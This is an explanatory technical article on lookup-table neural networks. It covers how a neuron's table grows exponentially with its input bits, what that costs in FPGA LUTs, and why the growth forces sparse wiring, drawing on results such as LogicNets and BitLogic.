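# Lookup-table neural networks: exponential table growth, limited fan-in and sparse wiring

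## Neurons as lookup tables

In a lookup-table neural network, each trained neuron is a stored table of outputs. Its few input bits form an address, and it outputs the table entry at that address without doing any arithmetic. According to *BitLogic* (Bührer, Plesner and colleagues, 2026), Bledsoe and Browning built pattern recognisers out of small addressed memories in 1959, and an image-recognition machine named WiSARD followed in 1984. Since about 2020, researchers have trained lookup-table networks with the same gradient methods used for ordinary neural networks. Most of these researchers work on programmable chips, which have many lookup tables but few multipliers. A smaller group uses tables because a person can read a small one as an explicit rule.

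### From a weighted sum to a table

An ordinary artificial neuron computes

y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_F x_F + b).

The x's are the neuron's inputs, and their number F is its fan-in. Training sets the weights w and the bias b. The activation function σ is a fixed nonlinear function of the sum. A common one, ReLU, changes negative sums to zero and leaves other sums unchanged. In a dense network, each neuron receives every output of the previous layer, so F is often in the hundreds.

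Each x can take billions of values, so nobody could tabulate this function without quantisation, which restricts each signal to the values that β bits can encode (two values for one bit, four for two). A neuron with F such signals then has a finite number of possible inputs. At Xilinx, a maker of programmable chips, Umuroglu, Akhauri and colleagues (2020) built the *LogicNets* design method on this fact. They feed the trained neuron every combination of input bits and record each output in a table. The table's address width is the total number of input bits, β × F, and every added bit doubles the table's size.

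The table matches the formula exactly on every input the neuron can receive, however complicated the neuron's internal computation. Umuroglu and colleagues describe a neuron with six one-bit inputs and a one-bit output, which has six weights and four parameters of batch normalisation (a rescaling step that steadies training). At 32 bits each, those ten numbers take 320 bits, while the table takes 64. With more bits per signal, the table quickly becomes larger than the parameters it replaces. Akhauri's bachelor's thesis from the same project, *Exposing Hardware Building Blocks to Machine Learning Frameworks* (2019), considers a neuron with three inputs, using 16 bits for each input and for the output. Its table would need about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ bits, more than 500 terabytes, to replace three weights and a bias.

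A small case shows the whole procedure. Take a neuron with three one-bit inputs, weights 1.4, 0.6 and −0.7, and bias −1.0, and let it output 1 when the sum is zero or more. It has eight possible inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.7 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.3 | 0 |
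| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |

Three rows end in 1. Rows 110 and 111 differ only in x₃, so x₃ makes no difference once x₁ and x₂ are both on. Rows 100 and 110 differ only in x₂. The neuron therefore comes down to

(x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₁ AND NOT x₃),

or in words: x₁ must be on, and besides that either x₂ is on or x₃ is off. An OR of ANDs like this one is a sum of products. The weights have dropped out of it, and some of what they held was never needed. Any first weight from 1.1 up to just under 1.7 gives the same eight outputs.

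In *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables*, Benamira, Guérand and colleagues (2023) read tables this way with named features. One example is a two-layer filter with four binary inputs, whose 16-row table contains a single 1. When the inputs are four yes/no facts about a person, that row gives the rule "born in the UK, did not go to university, not married, not born in the US". The last condition is redundant, since nobody is born in two countries. They remove it by marking the impossible rows as don't-care entries, which may take either value. They also limit every filter to nine input bits, or 512 rows. Rules tend to get longer as tables grow.

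Quantisation interferes with training because gradient descent adjusts each weight according to the slope of the error, and a rounding step has zero slope almost everywhere. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which uses the discrete values in the forward pass and the slopes of a smooth substitute in the backward pass. In *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks*, Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026) apply this estimator to the choice of gates and wires.

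### Three ways to obtain a network of tables

In LogicNets, the designer randomly wires ordinary neurons so that each receives only a few outputs of the previous layer (sparse connectivity), trains the network by standard backpropagation, and then tabulates each neuron. Umuroglu and colleagues simulated the finished circuits and got the same results as from the original software network. Any loss of accuracy therefore comes from training under the limits on wiring and signal precision, not from the conversion. NullaNet, a forerunner from 2018 that used dense layers, could also lose accuracy in the conversion. Its neurons were very wide, so the method only sampled their tables, and it gives no guarantee for input combinations outside the sample (Guo, 2025, *A Survey on LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Implemented in FPGAs*).

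One can also train the table entries directly, without a weighted sum. *Weightless Neural Networks for Efficient Edge Inference* (2022) describes the classical method, in which all entries start at 0 and each training example sets the entries it addresses to 1. One pass over the data is enough, but for decades the method hardly worked beyond a single layer. In *Differentiable Weightless Neural Networks* (2024), Bacellar, Susskind and colleagues showed how to train several layers with gradients. Each entry can be any real number during training, and its sign determines the bit that is finally stored.

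The slope with respect to an input bit is awkward to define, because an address cannot change by a small amount. Bacellar and colleagues start with a finite difference, subtracting the table's output with the bit at 0 from its output with the bit at 1. In the eight-row table above, at address 101, this gives 0 for x₁, +1 for x₂ and −1 for x₃. To raise the output, the earlier layers should therefore switch x₂ on or x₃ off, which matches the rule. In a six-input table this calculation uses only 7 of the 64 entries, so their final method sums over all of them and gives distant addresses less weight. *WARP Logic Neural Networks* (2026) criticises this method as an inaccurate approximation that makes deep models unstable. Mommen and colleagues instead have the table output a weighted average of all its entries during training. Each entry is squeezed between 0 and 1, and the squeeze sharpens until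 the entries are practically bits. They report stable training for networks up to six layers deep.

In a logic gate network, each node learns which two-input lookup table to use. A table with two input bits has four entries, so only 2⁴ = 16 different tables exist, among them AND, OR and XOR. In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) give each node 16 adjustable numbers and convert them into probabilities with the softmax function. They also replace each gate with a smooth formula (A AND B becomes A·B, A OR B becomes A + B − AB). During training, a node outputs the average of all 16 formulas, weighted by probability. After training, each node keeps only its most probable gate. On the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, this last step lowered accuracy by less than 0.1%, since most nodes had already converged to one gate. The wiring is chosen at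 random and stays fixed during training. Later researchers have extended the method to convolutional and recurrent networks, regression and time series, according to the summary in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026).

Networks that select each node's function by softmax stay with two inputs per node because they need a number for every possible table. A six-input table has 64 entries, which can be filled in 2⁶⁴ ways, or about 18 quintillion. Training the entries directly needs only 64 numbers.

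After training, the differences between the methods mostly disappear. A two-input gate is a four-row table, so a lookup-table network with two inputs per node is a logic gate network, as *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (2025) points out. Bührer and colleagues place nine published methods in one scheme and find that all of them end in the same truth-table format. They also trained the different node types with a single recipe, in two-layer networks with 32,000 nodes per layer. With four inputs per node, every type reached between 95.8% and 97.1% accuracy on MNIST. Logic gates, with two inputs, reached 93.5%, and Bührer and colleagues attribute most of that deficit to the smaller number of inputs. The evidence covers only shallow networks, where table size matters more than how training filled the table.

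### Logical tables and physical LUTs

LUT has two meanings in this literature. A logical table is the complete table of one neuron, whatever its size. A physical LUT is a component of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure after manufacture. Akhauri describes an FPGA as a two-dimensional grid of logic blocks joined by programmable wiring, with small tables and one-bit memories in each block. A physical LUT usually takes six input bits and stores 64 bits, so it can hold any Boolean function of those six inputs.

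A neuron with at most six input bits and one output bit fits into one six-input physical LUT. A wider neuron needs several. With seven input bits, one physical LUT stores the half of the table where the seventh bit is 0, another stores the half where it is 1, and a third uses the seventh bit to pick between them. Designers leave this division to logic synthesis, software that turns a Boolean function into a circuit and simplifies it, so the circuit often uses fewer LUTs than dividing the table directly would require.

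Chip designers turned to tables because FPGAs contain far more lookup tables (LUTs) than dedicated arithmetic blocks. The largest device in Akhauri's list has about 2.5 million physical LUTs and 2,880 arithmetic blocks, so a neural network that sends its multiplications to the arithmetic blocks soon runs out of them. Guo traces an intermediate step, binarised networks, which save arithmetic blocks by replacing multiplication with a comparison of single bits. These networks use each LUT only as a two-input gate, however, and still have to add up hundreds of results per neuron. Packing the whole neuron into a table removes the addition as well, which makes the network faster. Umuroglu and colleagues report answers in under 15 nanoseconds and hundreds of millions of answers per second.

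Benamira and colleagues look for explanations of neural networks that are global, covering the model's behaviour on all inputs, and exact, always giving the same output as the model. Many explanation tools are neither. A complete lookup table is both by construction, and it can serve as an explanation if it is small enough to read.

It is much less clear whether this can extend to language models. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026, preliminary version) converts a trained network into yes/no features joined by minimised tables. The wide tables cover only the rows that the data reach, so the conversion is approximate. When sorting tweets by emotion, the circuit made from the small language model DistilGPT2 scores 66.5%, compared with 74.7% for the model itself. A bag of word pieces, which only adds up one weight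 per piece of a word, scores 64.0%. When Li and colleagues also turn the attention step, which selects the other words the model draws on, into learned rules, accuracy drops to 57.4%, below the bag of word pieces.

### The recurring test tasks

Research on these networks repeatedly uses four tasks. In jet classification, the network uses 16 measurements of a jet, a spray of particles from a collision, to assign it to one of five classes. Such a network is meant to run in the filtering hardware at CERN, which must process 40 million events per second and respond within a microsecond. In network intrusion detection, the network decides whether a data packet is malicious. Umuroglu and colleagues use UNSW-NB15, a public dataset with 49 features per packet taken from simulated attacks. The other two tasks are classifying images from MNIST, which contains 784-pixel grey images of handwritten digits,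 and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten categories.

The input data must first be encoded as a few bits. LogicNets rounds each number to a short binary integer. Many of the other methods use a thermometer code, in which each bit records whether the value exceeds one of several rising thresholds. With thresholds at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, a value of 0.6 becomes 110. At the output, logic gate networks and their relatives usually divide the bits into one group per class and predict the class whose group has the most ones.

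MNIST is a much easier image task than CIFAR-10. The best configuration that Bührer and colleagues found, with 64,000 nodes per layer, scores 97.8% on MNIST and 58.1% on CIFAR-10. Coarse inputs also work unusually well on MNIST. One of their encoders sets its thresholds from the distribution of pixel values, and because most MNIST pixels are blank, all four thresholds landed at zero. Each pixel then contributed a single bit recording whether it was blank, yet the network scored slightly higher than with four or eight evenly spaced thresholds. A good MNIST result is therefore weak evidence that coarse inputs do little harm on other tasks.

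## How a neuron's table grows with its inputs

A table needs one entry for every address. A neuron with F inputs of β bits each has βF address bits, so there are 2^(βF) addresses. If the neuron outputs Y bits, its table holds Y × 2^(βF) bits. The table doesn't need to store the addresses, because the entries are in counting order. With three address bits, for example, address 101 is always the sixth entry.

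Because β and F are multiplied in the exponent, some ways of enlarging a neuron increase its table size far more than others. Six two-bit inputs require 4,096 entries. Adding a seventh two-bit input multiplies that by 4, to 16,384, while adding a third bit to each of the six inputs multiplies it by 64, to 262,144. An extra output bit adds only one bit to each entry. But one layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so, as Akhauri notes, limiting input bits also limits output bits.

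Lookup tables for dense layers would be far too large to store. A neuron that reads all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, at one bit per pixel, would need a table with 2^784 entries, a number with 237 digits.

### The break-even with stored weights

Storing a neuron as weights takes one more number for each added input. Umuroglu and colleagues assume 32 bits per number, so a neuron with F inputs takes 32 × (F + 4) bits for its F weights and four normalisation values. Storing the same neuron as a lookup table takes 2^F bits if each input and the output have one bit.

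| One-bit inputs | Weights and normalisation (bits) | Table (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 320 | 64 |
| 7 | 352 | 128 |
| 8 | 384 | 256 |
| 9 | 416 | 512 |
| 10 | 448 | 1,024 |
| 16 | 640 | 65,536 |
| 20 | 768 | 1,048,576 |
| 32 | 1,152 | 4,294,967,296 |

A neuron's lookup table takes less memory than the weights up to eight inputs, and more from nine onward. At 32 inputs, the table takes about 537 megabytes and the weights take 144 bytes.

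This way of counting favours the table, because many networks store their weights in far fewer than 32 bits. With 8 bits per number, the table is smaller only up to six inputs. With two-bit signals and 32-bit weights, it is smaller only up to three. The break-even point moves little because the table doubles in size with each added input bit. Even weights of 1,000 bits each would raise it only to 14 one-bit inputs.

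### The cost in physical LUTs

On an FPGA, a table spread over several physical LUTs needs additional LUTs to select the right output. With six-input LUTs, a seven-bit table takes three, two for storage and one as the selector. An eight-bit table takes five. Four each store a quarter of the table, and the fifth selects among their outputs using the two remaining address bits. The four outputs and two address bits fill its six inputs.

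Larger tables repeat this arrangement. With 12 input bits, 64 LUTs store the table's 4,096 entries. A row of 16 selectors reduces the 64 outputs to 16, four more selectors reduce those to four, and a last one picks the answer. That makes 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 LUTs for each output bit. Every row is a quarter as large as the one before, so the whole circuit is about 4/3 the size of its first row, which has 2^(X−6) LUTs for X input bits. Umuroglu and colleagues give the exact count for X input bits and Y output bits:

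LUTs = (Y/3) × (2^(X−4) − (−1)^X).

The term (−1)^X accounts for odd widths, where the last selector chooses between two signals instead of four. Akhauri derives the same formula by adding one input bit at a time. Each added bit doubles the circuit. When X becomes odd, one more LUT joins the two copies. When X becomes even, the two copies' last selectors merge into one four-way selector, which saves one LUT. For six to eleven input bits, each output bit needs 1, 3, 5, 11, 21 and 43 LUTs respectively. Each further output bit needs its own copy of the circuit with different contents, so the number of LUTs is proportional to Y.

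Umuroglu and colleagues apply the formula to a neuron with six two-bit inputs and a two-bit output. It has 12 input bits and needs 2 × 85 = 170 LUTs, so a network of 128 such neurons needs 21,760. A single neuron with 32 input bits and one output bit would need 89,478,485 LUTs. The largest chip in Akhauri's list has about 2.5 million, so this neuron would fill 35 of them. The same chip could hold only one neuron with 26 input bits, which would need about 1.4 million LUTs.

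FPGAs also have dedicated selector circuits beside their LUTs, which can take over some of the selecting. Umuroglu and colleagues point out that these circuits reduce the number of LUTs needed, but the number still grows exponentially. Even if they did all the selecting, only about a quarter of the LUTs would be removed, because the 2^(X−6) LUTs that store the entries would still be needed.

Ordinary arithmetic grows much more slowly. For dense layers that add up weighted inputs in logic, Akhauri's software estimates the LUTs per neuron as

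1.07 × (inputs) × (bits per input) × (bits per weight) + 10.8.

With two-bit inputs and four-bit weights, a five-input neuron needs about 54 LUTs by this estimate if it is computed with arithmetic, and 42 if it is stored as a table. With six inputs, arithmetic needs 62 LUTs and the table 170. At 32 inputs, arithmetic needs only about 285 LUTs, while the table would need roughly 8 × 10¹⁷. The comparison slightly favors arithmetic because a table can use weights of any precision without needing more LUTs, but this matters only for small neurons.

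### Large tables with small circuits

The circuit-size formula applies to a circuit that stores every table entry, but some functions can be computed with a much smaller circuit. The AND of 32 bits has a table of 4.3 billion entries, all but one of them 0, yet seven six-input LUTs can compute it. Logic synthesis looks for these smaller circuits.

For most functions the gap is small. In *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949), Claude Shannon proved that some functions of n bits need circuits with about 2^n/n relay contacts (electrically operated switches), as Jukna (2012) recounts in *Our Adversary*. Shannon's proof covers almost all functions. The same bound holds for two-input logic gates. Beame (2008) proves this in *Circuit Size versus Uniform Complexity* by comparing the number of functions with the number of small circuits.

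A table with n input bits has 2^n entries, which can be filled in 2^(2^n) ways. In a circuit with S gates, each gate performs AND, OR or NOT and takes each of its inputs from one of the S gates, one of the n input bits, or a constant 0 or 1. Each gate has at most 3 × (S + n + 2)² possible configurations. Beame multiplies these counts over all gates and by the S choices of output gate, then divides by S! because the same gates can be numbered in S! ways. For S ≥ n + 2, circuits with S gates can therefore compute at most (12eS)^(S+1) different functions, where e is about 2.718.

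Circuits of S gates can compute a sizeable share of all 2^(2^n) tables only if (S + 1) × log₂(12eS) comes close to 2^n. The logarithm is roughly n at the relevant sizes, so S must be roughly 2^n/n. With 16 inputs, for example, circuits of 3,000 gates compute at most about 2^49,752 of the 2^65,536 functions, which is fewer than one in 2^15,000.

The argument can also be read as a statement about compression, because a circuit diagram describes its table. Describing each gate takes about n bits, most of which record where its inputs come from. A circuit of 2^n/n gates therefore takes about as many bits to write down as the table, so it achieves practically no compression, according to *On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity* (2025).

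In 1958 Oleg Lupanov found a construction that computes any function of n bits with 2^n/n gates, plus a correction that becomes negligible by comparison as n grows. *Separating Circuits* (Xu, 2021) gives a version in which a few of the input bits choose a row of the table and the others choose a column. The construction divides the rows into blocks. In a block of s rows, the columns can have at most 2^s different patterns, so many columns repeat, and the circuit builds each pattern only once. This sharing reduces the number of gates by a factor of about n compared with using a separate gate for each table entry. For a typical function, no circuit can be substantially smaller.

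A trained neuron is not a typical function, because all the entries in its table come from one weighted sum. A circuit that calculates the sum computes the whole table, and by Akhauri's estimate such a circuit grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. If all weights are equal, the neuron checks whether at least k of its n inputs are on. Jukna cites a theorem by Markov that k × (n − k + 1) contacts are enough for this in a network that also has one-way wires. The network can be a grid in which a path climbs one level for each input that is on and reaches the output at level k. For 32 inputs and a threshold of 16, that makes 272 contacts. Neurons with unequal weights are also limited to a small share of the possible functions. For a neuron with 16 inputs, 16 weights and four normalisation values at 32 bits each have at most 2^640 settings, so they can produce only a minute fraction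 of the 2^65,536 possible tables.

Synthesis may still fail to find the small circuit. In LogicNets, the synthesis software receives only the finished table, not the sum behind it. Akhauri notes that logic minimisation is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, so practical tools rely on rules of thumb. Proving that a particular table has no small circuit is just as hard. Although almost all functions need exponentially many gates, Xu reports that the best lower bound for any explicitly described function in the class NP (problems whose solutions are easy to check) is only about 3.1n gates. A synthesised circuit therefore shows how many LUTs are enough for a neuron, but a much smaller circuit may exist.

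### Modelled and synthesised sizes

Umuroglu and colleagues compared the formula's results with the output of a commercial synthesis tool for six networks, three for jet classification and three for intrusion detection. The second column gives the usual neuron width, though some first and last layers differ.

| Network | Inputs × bits | Modelled LUTs | Synthesised LUTs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
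| Jets, small | 3 × 2 | 330 | 214 | 1.5× |
| Jets, medium | 4 × 3 | 42,075 | 14,428 | 2.9× |
| Jets, large | 4 × 3 | 303,285 | 37,931 | 8× |
| Intrusion, small | 7 × 2 | 473,308 | 3,586 | 132× |
| Intrusion, medium | 7 × 2 | 754,292 | 15,949 | 47× |
| Intrusion, large | 5 × 3 | 1,021,175 | 25,050 | 41× |

The average reduction is 39-fold, but it is far larger for intrusion detection than for jets. Umuroglu and colleagues identify two causes. Sparse random wiring leaves many neurons with no path to the output, and synthesis deletes them. Many of the remaining tables also simplify to circuits much smaller than the formula predicts.

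The small intrusion network shows both effects. It has 593 neurons in its first layer, 100 in its second and one output neuron, and the formula assigns 682 LUTs to each. But the output neuron reads only seven neurons of the second layer, and those seven read at most 49 neurons of the first. At least 637 of the 694 neurons therefore do not affect the output. Deleting them reduces the modelled total from 473,308 to at most 38,874 LUTs. Simpler tables account for most of the remaining elevenfold drop to 3,586. Much of the 132-fold reduction is therefore due to the network being badly proportioned.

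Simplification can save little in the small jet network, because its neurons have six input bits and each output bit already fits into one LUT. If each neuron's inputs are chosen at random, about 116 of the 165 neurons can be expected to have a path to an output. At two LUTs each, they would need 232, close to the 214 reported after synthesis.

The medium intrusion network has two more layers than the small one, and the number of neurons connected to the output can grow up to sevenfold with each layer back. Under random wiring, roughly 740 of its 1,106 neurons should be connected. Deleting the others would reduce the network's modelled size by only about a third, so most of the 47-fold reduction must come from simplifying the remaining tables. This is better evidence that trained neurons have simple tables.

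In the small intrusion network, Umuroglu and colleagues found that individual neurons with 14 input bits and two output bits, modelled at 682 LUTs each, took between 10 and 262 after synthesis, along with some dedicated selectors. Shannon's argument implies that almost every table of this size needs more than 262 LUTs. The table has 32,768 bits, while a circuit of 262 six-input LUTs can be described in fewer than 30,000, counting 64 bits for the contents of each LUT plus the sources of its six inputs. The dedicated selectors add only a little to this description. Even the neuron that used the most LUTs was therefore simpler than a random function. Part of the reduction may have come from the wiring, since a neuron also needs fewer LUTs when an earlier neuron always outputs the same value and one of its input bits drops out.

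Akhauri had earlier measured reductions of between 1.4-fold and 9.5-fold on other networks. He suspected that larger networks shrink more, but called for further tests, and his own figures don't consistently support this. One jet network shrank 6.4-fold, from 45,220 modelled LUTs to 7,117, while another with twice as many modelled LUTs shrank only 4.1-fold. The synthesis tool had moved some of the first network's tables into separate memory blocks, so its LUT count leaves out part of the hardware.

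The formula is therefore useful as a worst case for planning, but it predicts the size of the final circuit poorly. Akhauri acknowledges that relying on it restricted his search, because he ruled out some wider neurons as too large for any chip.

A small final circuit does not avoid the exponential work that comes before synthesis, since the software must first evaluate the neuron on every address and write out the table. Akhauri measured the size of the resulting design file for a single neuron and the time needed to write it:

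| Address width | Minutes to write | Megabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 18 | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 33.7 | 29 |

Both columns roughly double with each added bit. His program wrote the tables one after another, so a layer of 64 neurons with 20 input bits each would have taken about 36 hours. Running the work in parallel would be faster, but 64 processors would allow only six more input bits per neuron in the same time.

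## Limiting the number of inputs per neuron

A network made of complete tables needs sparse wiring because each table grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This argument has four steps, and designers have ways to avoid three of them.

1. A complete table lists an output for every combination of its input bits, so X input bits require 2^X entries. Incomplete tables, such as the sampled ones in NullaNet, avoid this.
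2. A chip can store only a limited number of entries. A compressible table, such as the AND of 32 bits, gets by with a much smaller circuit.
3. A table's address width therefore cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries that fit on the chip.
4. Most layers have more outputs than that. Several small tables per neuron can together read more of them than one table could.

Without one of these exceptions, each neuron can receive only a few of the previous layer's outputs.

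Even a much larger chip allows only a modestly wider dense layer. By the LUT formula, the largest chip in Akhauri's list could hold a single dense layer of 22 one-bit neurons, each reading 22 one-bit signals. With a million times as many LUTs, both numbers would rise to 41. Umuroglu and colleagues limited address width to 15 bits so that their networks would fit on one FPGA, and they list the inability to convert ordinary dense networks as one of the method's two main limitations. This argument is only about hardware use and is no reason to expect a sparse network to be as accurate as a dense one.

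Of the exceptions, sampling a table gives up exactness, and compression still requires writing out the complete table first. Using several tables per neuron seems to have the smallest drawback. *Enhancing LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Inference through Architecture and Connectivity Optimization* (2026) reports that adding the outputs of two tables improved accuracy by 0.6 to 2.7 percentage points while making the tables two to three times larger. Achieving similar gains by giving each table more inputs made the tables 256 to 1,024 times larger, equivalent to eight to ten extra address bits.

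The limit is a particular problem for convolutional networks, the usual choice for images. A convolutional neuron reads a small window of the image across all channels (the separate feature maps that the previous layer produces), and the network applies the same neuron at every position. A 3 × 3 window over 32 channels contains 288 signals, but Andronic, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *ConvLUT*, consider only four to six inputs practical on an FPGA. Cutting 288 inputs to six discards most of the window, and they warn that doing so naively lowers accuracy. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that tables alone can replace a large convolutional network or a transformer, the architecture behind language models.

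### How much of the input one output can depend on

A neuron with few inputs can still depend on many parts of the original input through the layers before it. If each neuron has at most F inputs, a first-layer neuron depends on at most F parts of the original input, and a second-layer neuron depends on at most F × F. Each further layer multiplies the limit by F, which gives F^L after L layers.

| Inputs per neuron | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | Layers needed for 784 pixels |
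|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 216 | 1,296 | 4 |

With six inputs per neuron, a single output needs at least four layers to depend on every pixel of an MNIST digit, assuming one bit per pixel. If a thermometer code turns each pixel into eight bits and each table input takes one bit, there are 6,272 input bits, and the output needs at least five layers to depend on all of them.

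In a real network, an output usually connects back to fewer than F^L pixels, because different paths lead to the same pixel. With six inputs per neuron, four layers and random wiring, the 1,296 paths behind one output would reach only about 635 of the 784 pixels, even if no paths overlapped in the hidden layers.

Tables that ignore some of their inputs reduce the reach further. In a four-layer logic gate network trained on CIFAR-10, Petersen and colleagues found that many gates in the second and third layers just pass on one input or its negation. Such a gate uses up a layer without extending the reach. Gates with a constant output are worse, because they pass on nothing from earlier layers. Petersen and colleagues rarely saw constant gates, but their wiring was fixed. When Mommen and colleagues trained all the connections as well, constant gates became the most common type in every layer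 but the last. Banning them from the hidden layers prevented a loss of accuracy in networks with more than four layers.

An output can also have more inputs within reach during training than in the finished circuit. In *LILogic Net*, Fojcik, Zioma and Armaitis (2025) use training to select each gate's inputs from a small set of candidates. With eight candidates per choice, two layers offer up to 64 paths to the input, though they note that the learned wiring may cover only some of them. Each finished gate has two inputs, so one output of a two-layer circuit can depend on at most four circuit inputs.

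Andronic and colleagues use the F^L rule to cover more of a convolutional window. Several first-layer neurons each take F signals from the same window, and a second-layer neuron combines F of their outputs. The second-layer neuron can then depend on up to F² signals, or 36 of the 288 in the example above if F is six. More layers raise this limit further. On CIFAR-10, their networks score at least 20 percentage points higher than earlier table networks without convolutions. The gain is not due only to the wider coverage, since the design also reuses each neuron across the image and removes connections gradually during training.

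According to *LUNA* (2025), a design for reading out quantum bits, networks limited to about six to eight inputs per neuron often have to be deeper or wider to compensate. But deep table networks are hard to train. Bührer and colleagues saw accuracy fall rapidly with depth in pilot runs and kept to two layers. Mommen and colleagues trained six-input tables with freely learned wiring and reached 98.9% on MNIST with two layers, but only 93.7% with six. The six-layer network had scored 99.2% before they rounded the table entries to bits, so the loss came from the rounding. Their two-input networks with fixed wiring showed no such decline between three and six layers.

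An, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks*, blame part of the problem on random wiring, which mixes the training signals from different outputs. In their alternative, each gate combines one signal from the previous layer with one bit directly from the network's input. With this wiring, accuracy kept improving up to 150 layers. Each layer adds at most one new input bit, so an output after 150 layers depends on at most 151 bits. The improvement therefore did not come from exponential growth in the number of input bits that each output depends on.

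### What the final count adds

In most of these networks, no single output needs to depend on the whole image, because each class score is the number of 1s in that class's group of outputs. Brändle, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *From MNIST to ImageNet*, call this stage a Group-Sum layer. If a network has L layers, F inputs per neuron, and G final outputs divided equally among C classes, each class score can depend on up to (G/C) × F^L inputs. Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers*, sort heartbeats into four classes with 8,000 gates in the last layer, so each score ranges from 0 to 2,000.

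Counting the table outputs for each class makes even a single layer useful. One network that Mommen and colleagues trained on MNIST has a single layer of 2,000 randomly wired six-input tables. Each table reads at most six pixels, but the 200 tables for each class should together read about 615 different pixels, and the network reaches 94.6% accuracy.

Counting cannot replace depth entirely, because it only adds up separate pieces of evidence, each based on at most F^L input bits, and some questions cannot be answered by any such sum. For example, suppose a two-class network must decide whether n input bits contain an even or odd number of ones, where n is larger than F^L. It answers "even" if the "even" count is at least as high as the "odd" count.

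The margin is the "even" count minus the "odd" count, and the total is the sum of the margins for all even inputs minus the sum for all odd inputs. Each counted output ignores at least one of the n bits. Flipping that bit turns an even input into an odd one without changing the output, so the output's contributions cancel in pairs and the total is zero. If the network always answered correctly, the margin would be zero or more for every even input and negative for every odd one, so the total would be positive. Therefore, no such network can always be right. With four-input tables and two layers, the task becomes impossible at 17 bits, however many tables each layer has. Recognising digits probably doesn't require computing anything like parity, which may be why shallow networks do well on MNIST.

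The counting stage is a neuron with hundreds of inputs. It avoids exponential table growth because it adds its inputs instead of looking up the answer, but the adders take up space. In a network by Bührer and colleagues with 8,000 four-input tables per layer, the two table layers use 15,250 LUTs and the counting stage uses another 10,883.

Counting also gives every output in a group the same weight. Bührer and colleagues multiplied the ten class counts by a trained 10 × 10 matrix of eight-bit weights before choosing the class. This raised MNIST accuracy from 91.1% to 95.8% with 8,000 tables per layer, but only from 97.1% to 97.8% with 32,000. The matrix used about 39 of the chip's arithmetic blocks. Weighting the counts can therefore recover some of the accuracy that narrow networks lack, without giving any table more inputs.

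### The BitLogic comparison

Published results are a poor guide to the best number of inputs, because each method comes with its own input encoding, wiring rule and training procedure. With BitLogic, Bührer and colleagues put these choices into one framework and vary them one at a time. All the networks have two layers of tables and train for 100 passes through the data at a constant learning rate. They train each configuration with two random seeds and average the results. They measure accuracy after converting the tables to bits, and simulations of the exported hardware gave the same answers.

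To compare different numbers of inputs, they trained the table entries directly, encoded each pixel with eight thresholds and ended with a plain count. Because the framework treated wiring as a separate choice, each table input could be connected to any one of eight candidate sources. The hardware requirements cover only the two table layers. "Gates" measure area on a chip manufactured for one fixed circuit, in units of a two-input NAND gate.

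| Inputs per table | Accuracy, 8,000 tables per layer | 16,000 | 32,000 | Gates at 8,000 | LUTs at 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.69% | 89.58% | 93.75% | 11,358 | 7,085 |
| 4 | 91.13% | 94.85% | 97.12% | 60,673 | 15,250 |
| 6 | 93.83% | 96.44% | 97.61% | 248,588 | 16,134 |

More inputs per table are better at every layer width. Going from two inputs to four helps most, and the benefit of extra inputs shrinks as the layers get wider. Going from four to six adds 2.7 percentage points at 8,000 tables per layer, but only 0.5 at 32,000.

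A six-input table has 16 times as many entries as a two-input table. At the same width of 8,000 tables per layer, a six-input network needs about 22 times as many gates as a two-input network, but only 2.3 times as many LUTs on an FPGA. A physical LUT has six inputs whether the function uses them or not, so the 16,000 six-input tables take about one LUT each. The 16,000 two-input tables take less than half a LUT each on average, because synthesis merges neighbouring gates into one LUT.

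Networks with two-input tables at a width of 32,000 and six-input tables at a width of 8,000 reach nearly the same accuracy, 93.75% and 93.83%. Results differed very little between the two seeds, but with only 10,000 test images, accuracies at this level are uncertain by roughly half a percentage point. Bührer and colleagues measured hardware requirements only at a width of 8,000. They report that these requirements grow almost linearly with width, so the next table estimates them for the two wider networks by scaling in proportion to width.

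| Inputs per table | Tables per layer | Accuracy | Gates | LUTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32,000 | 93.75% | about 45,000 | about 28,000 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 94.85% | about 121,000 | about 30,500 |
| 6 | 8,000 | 93.83% | 248,588 | 16,134 |

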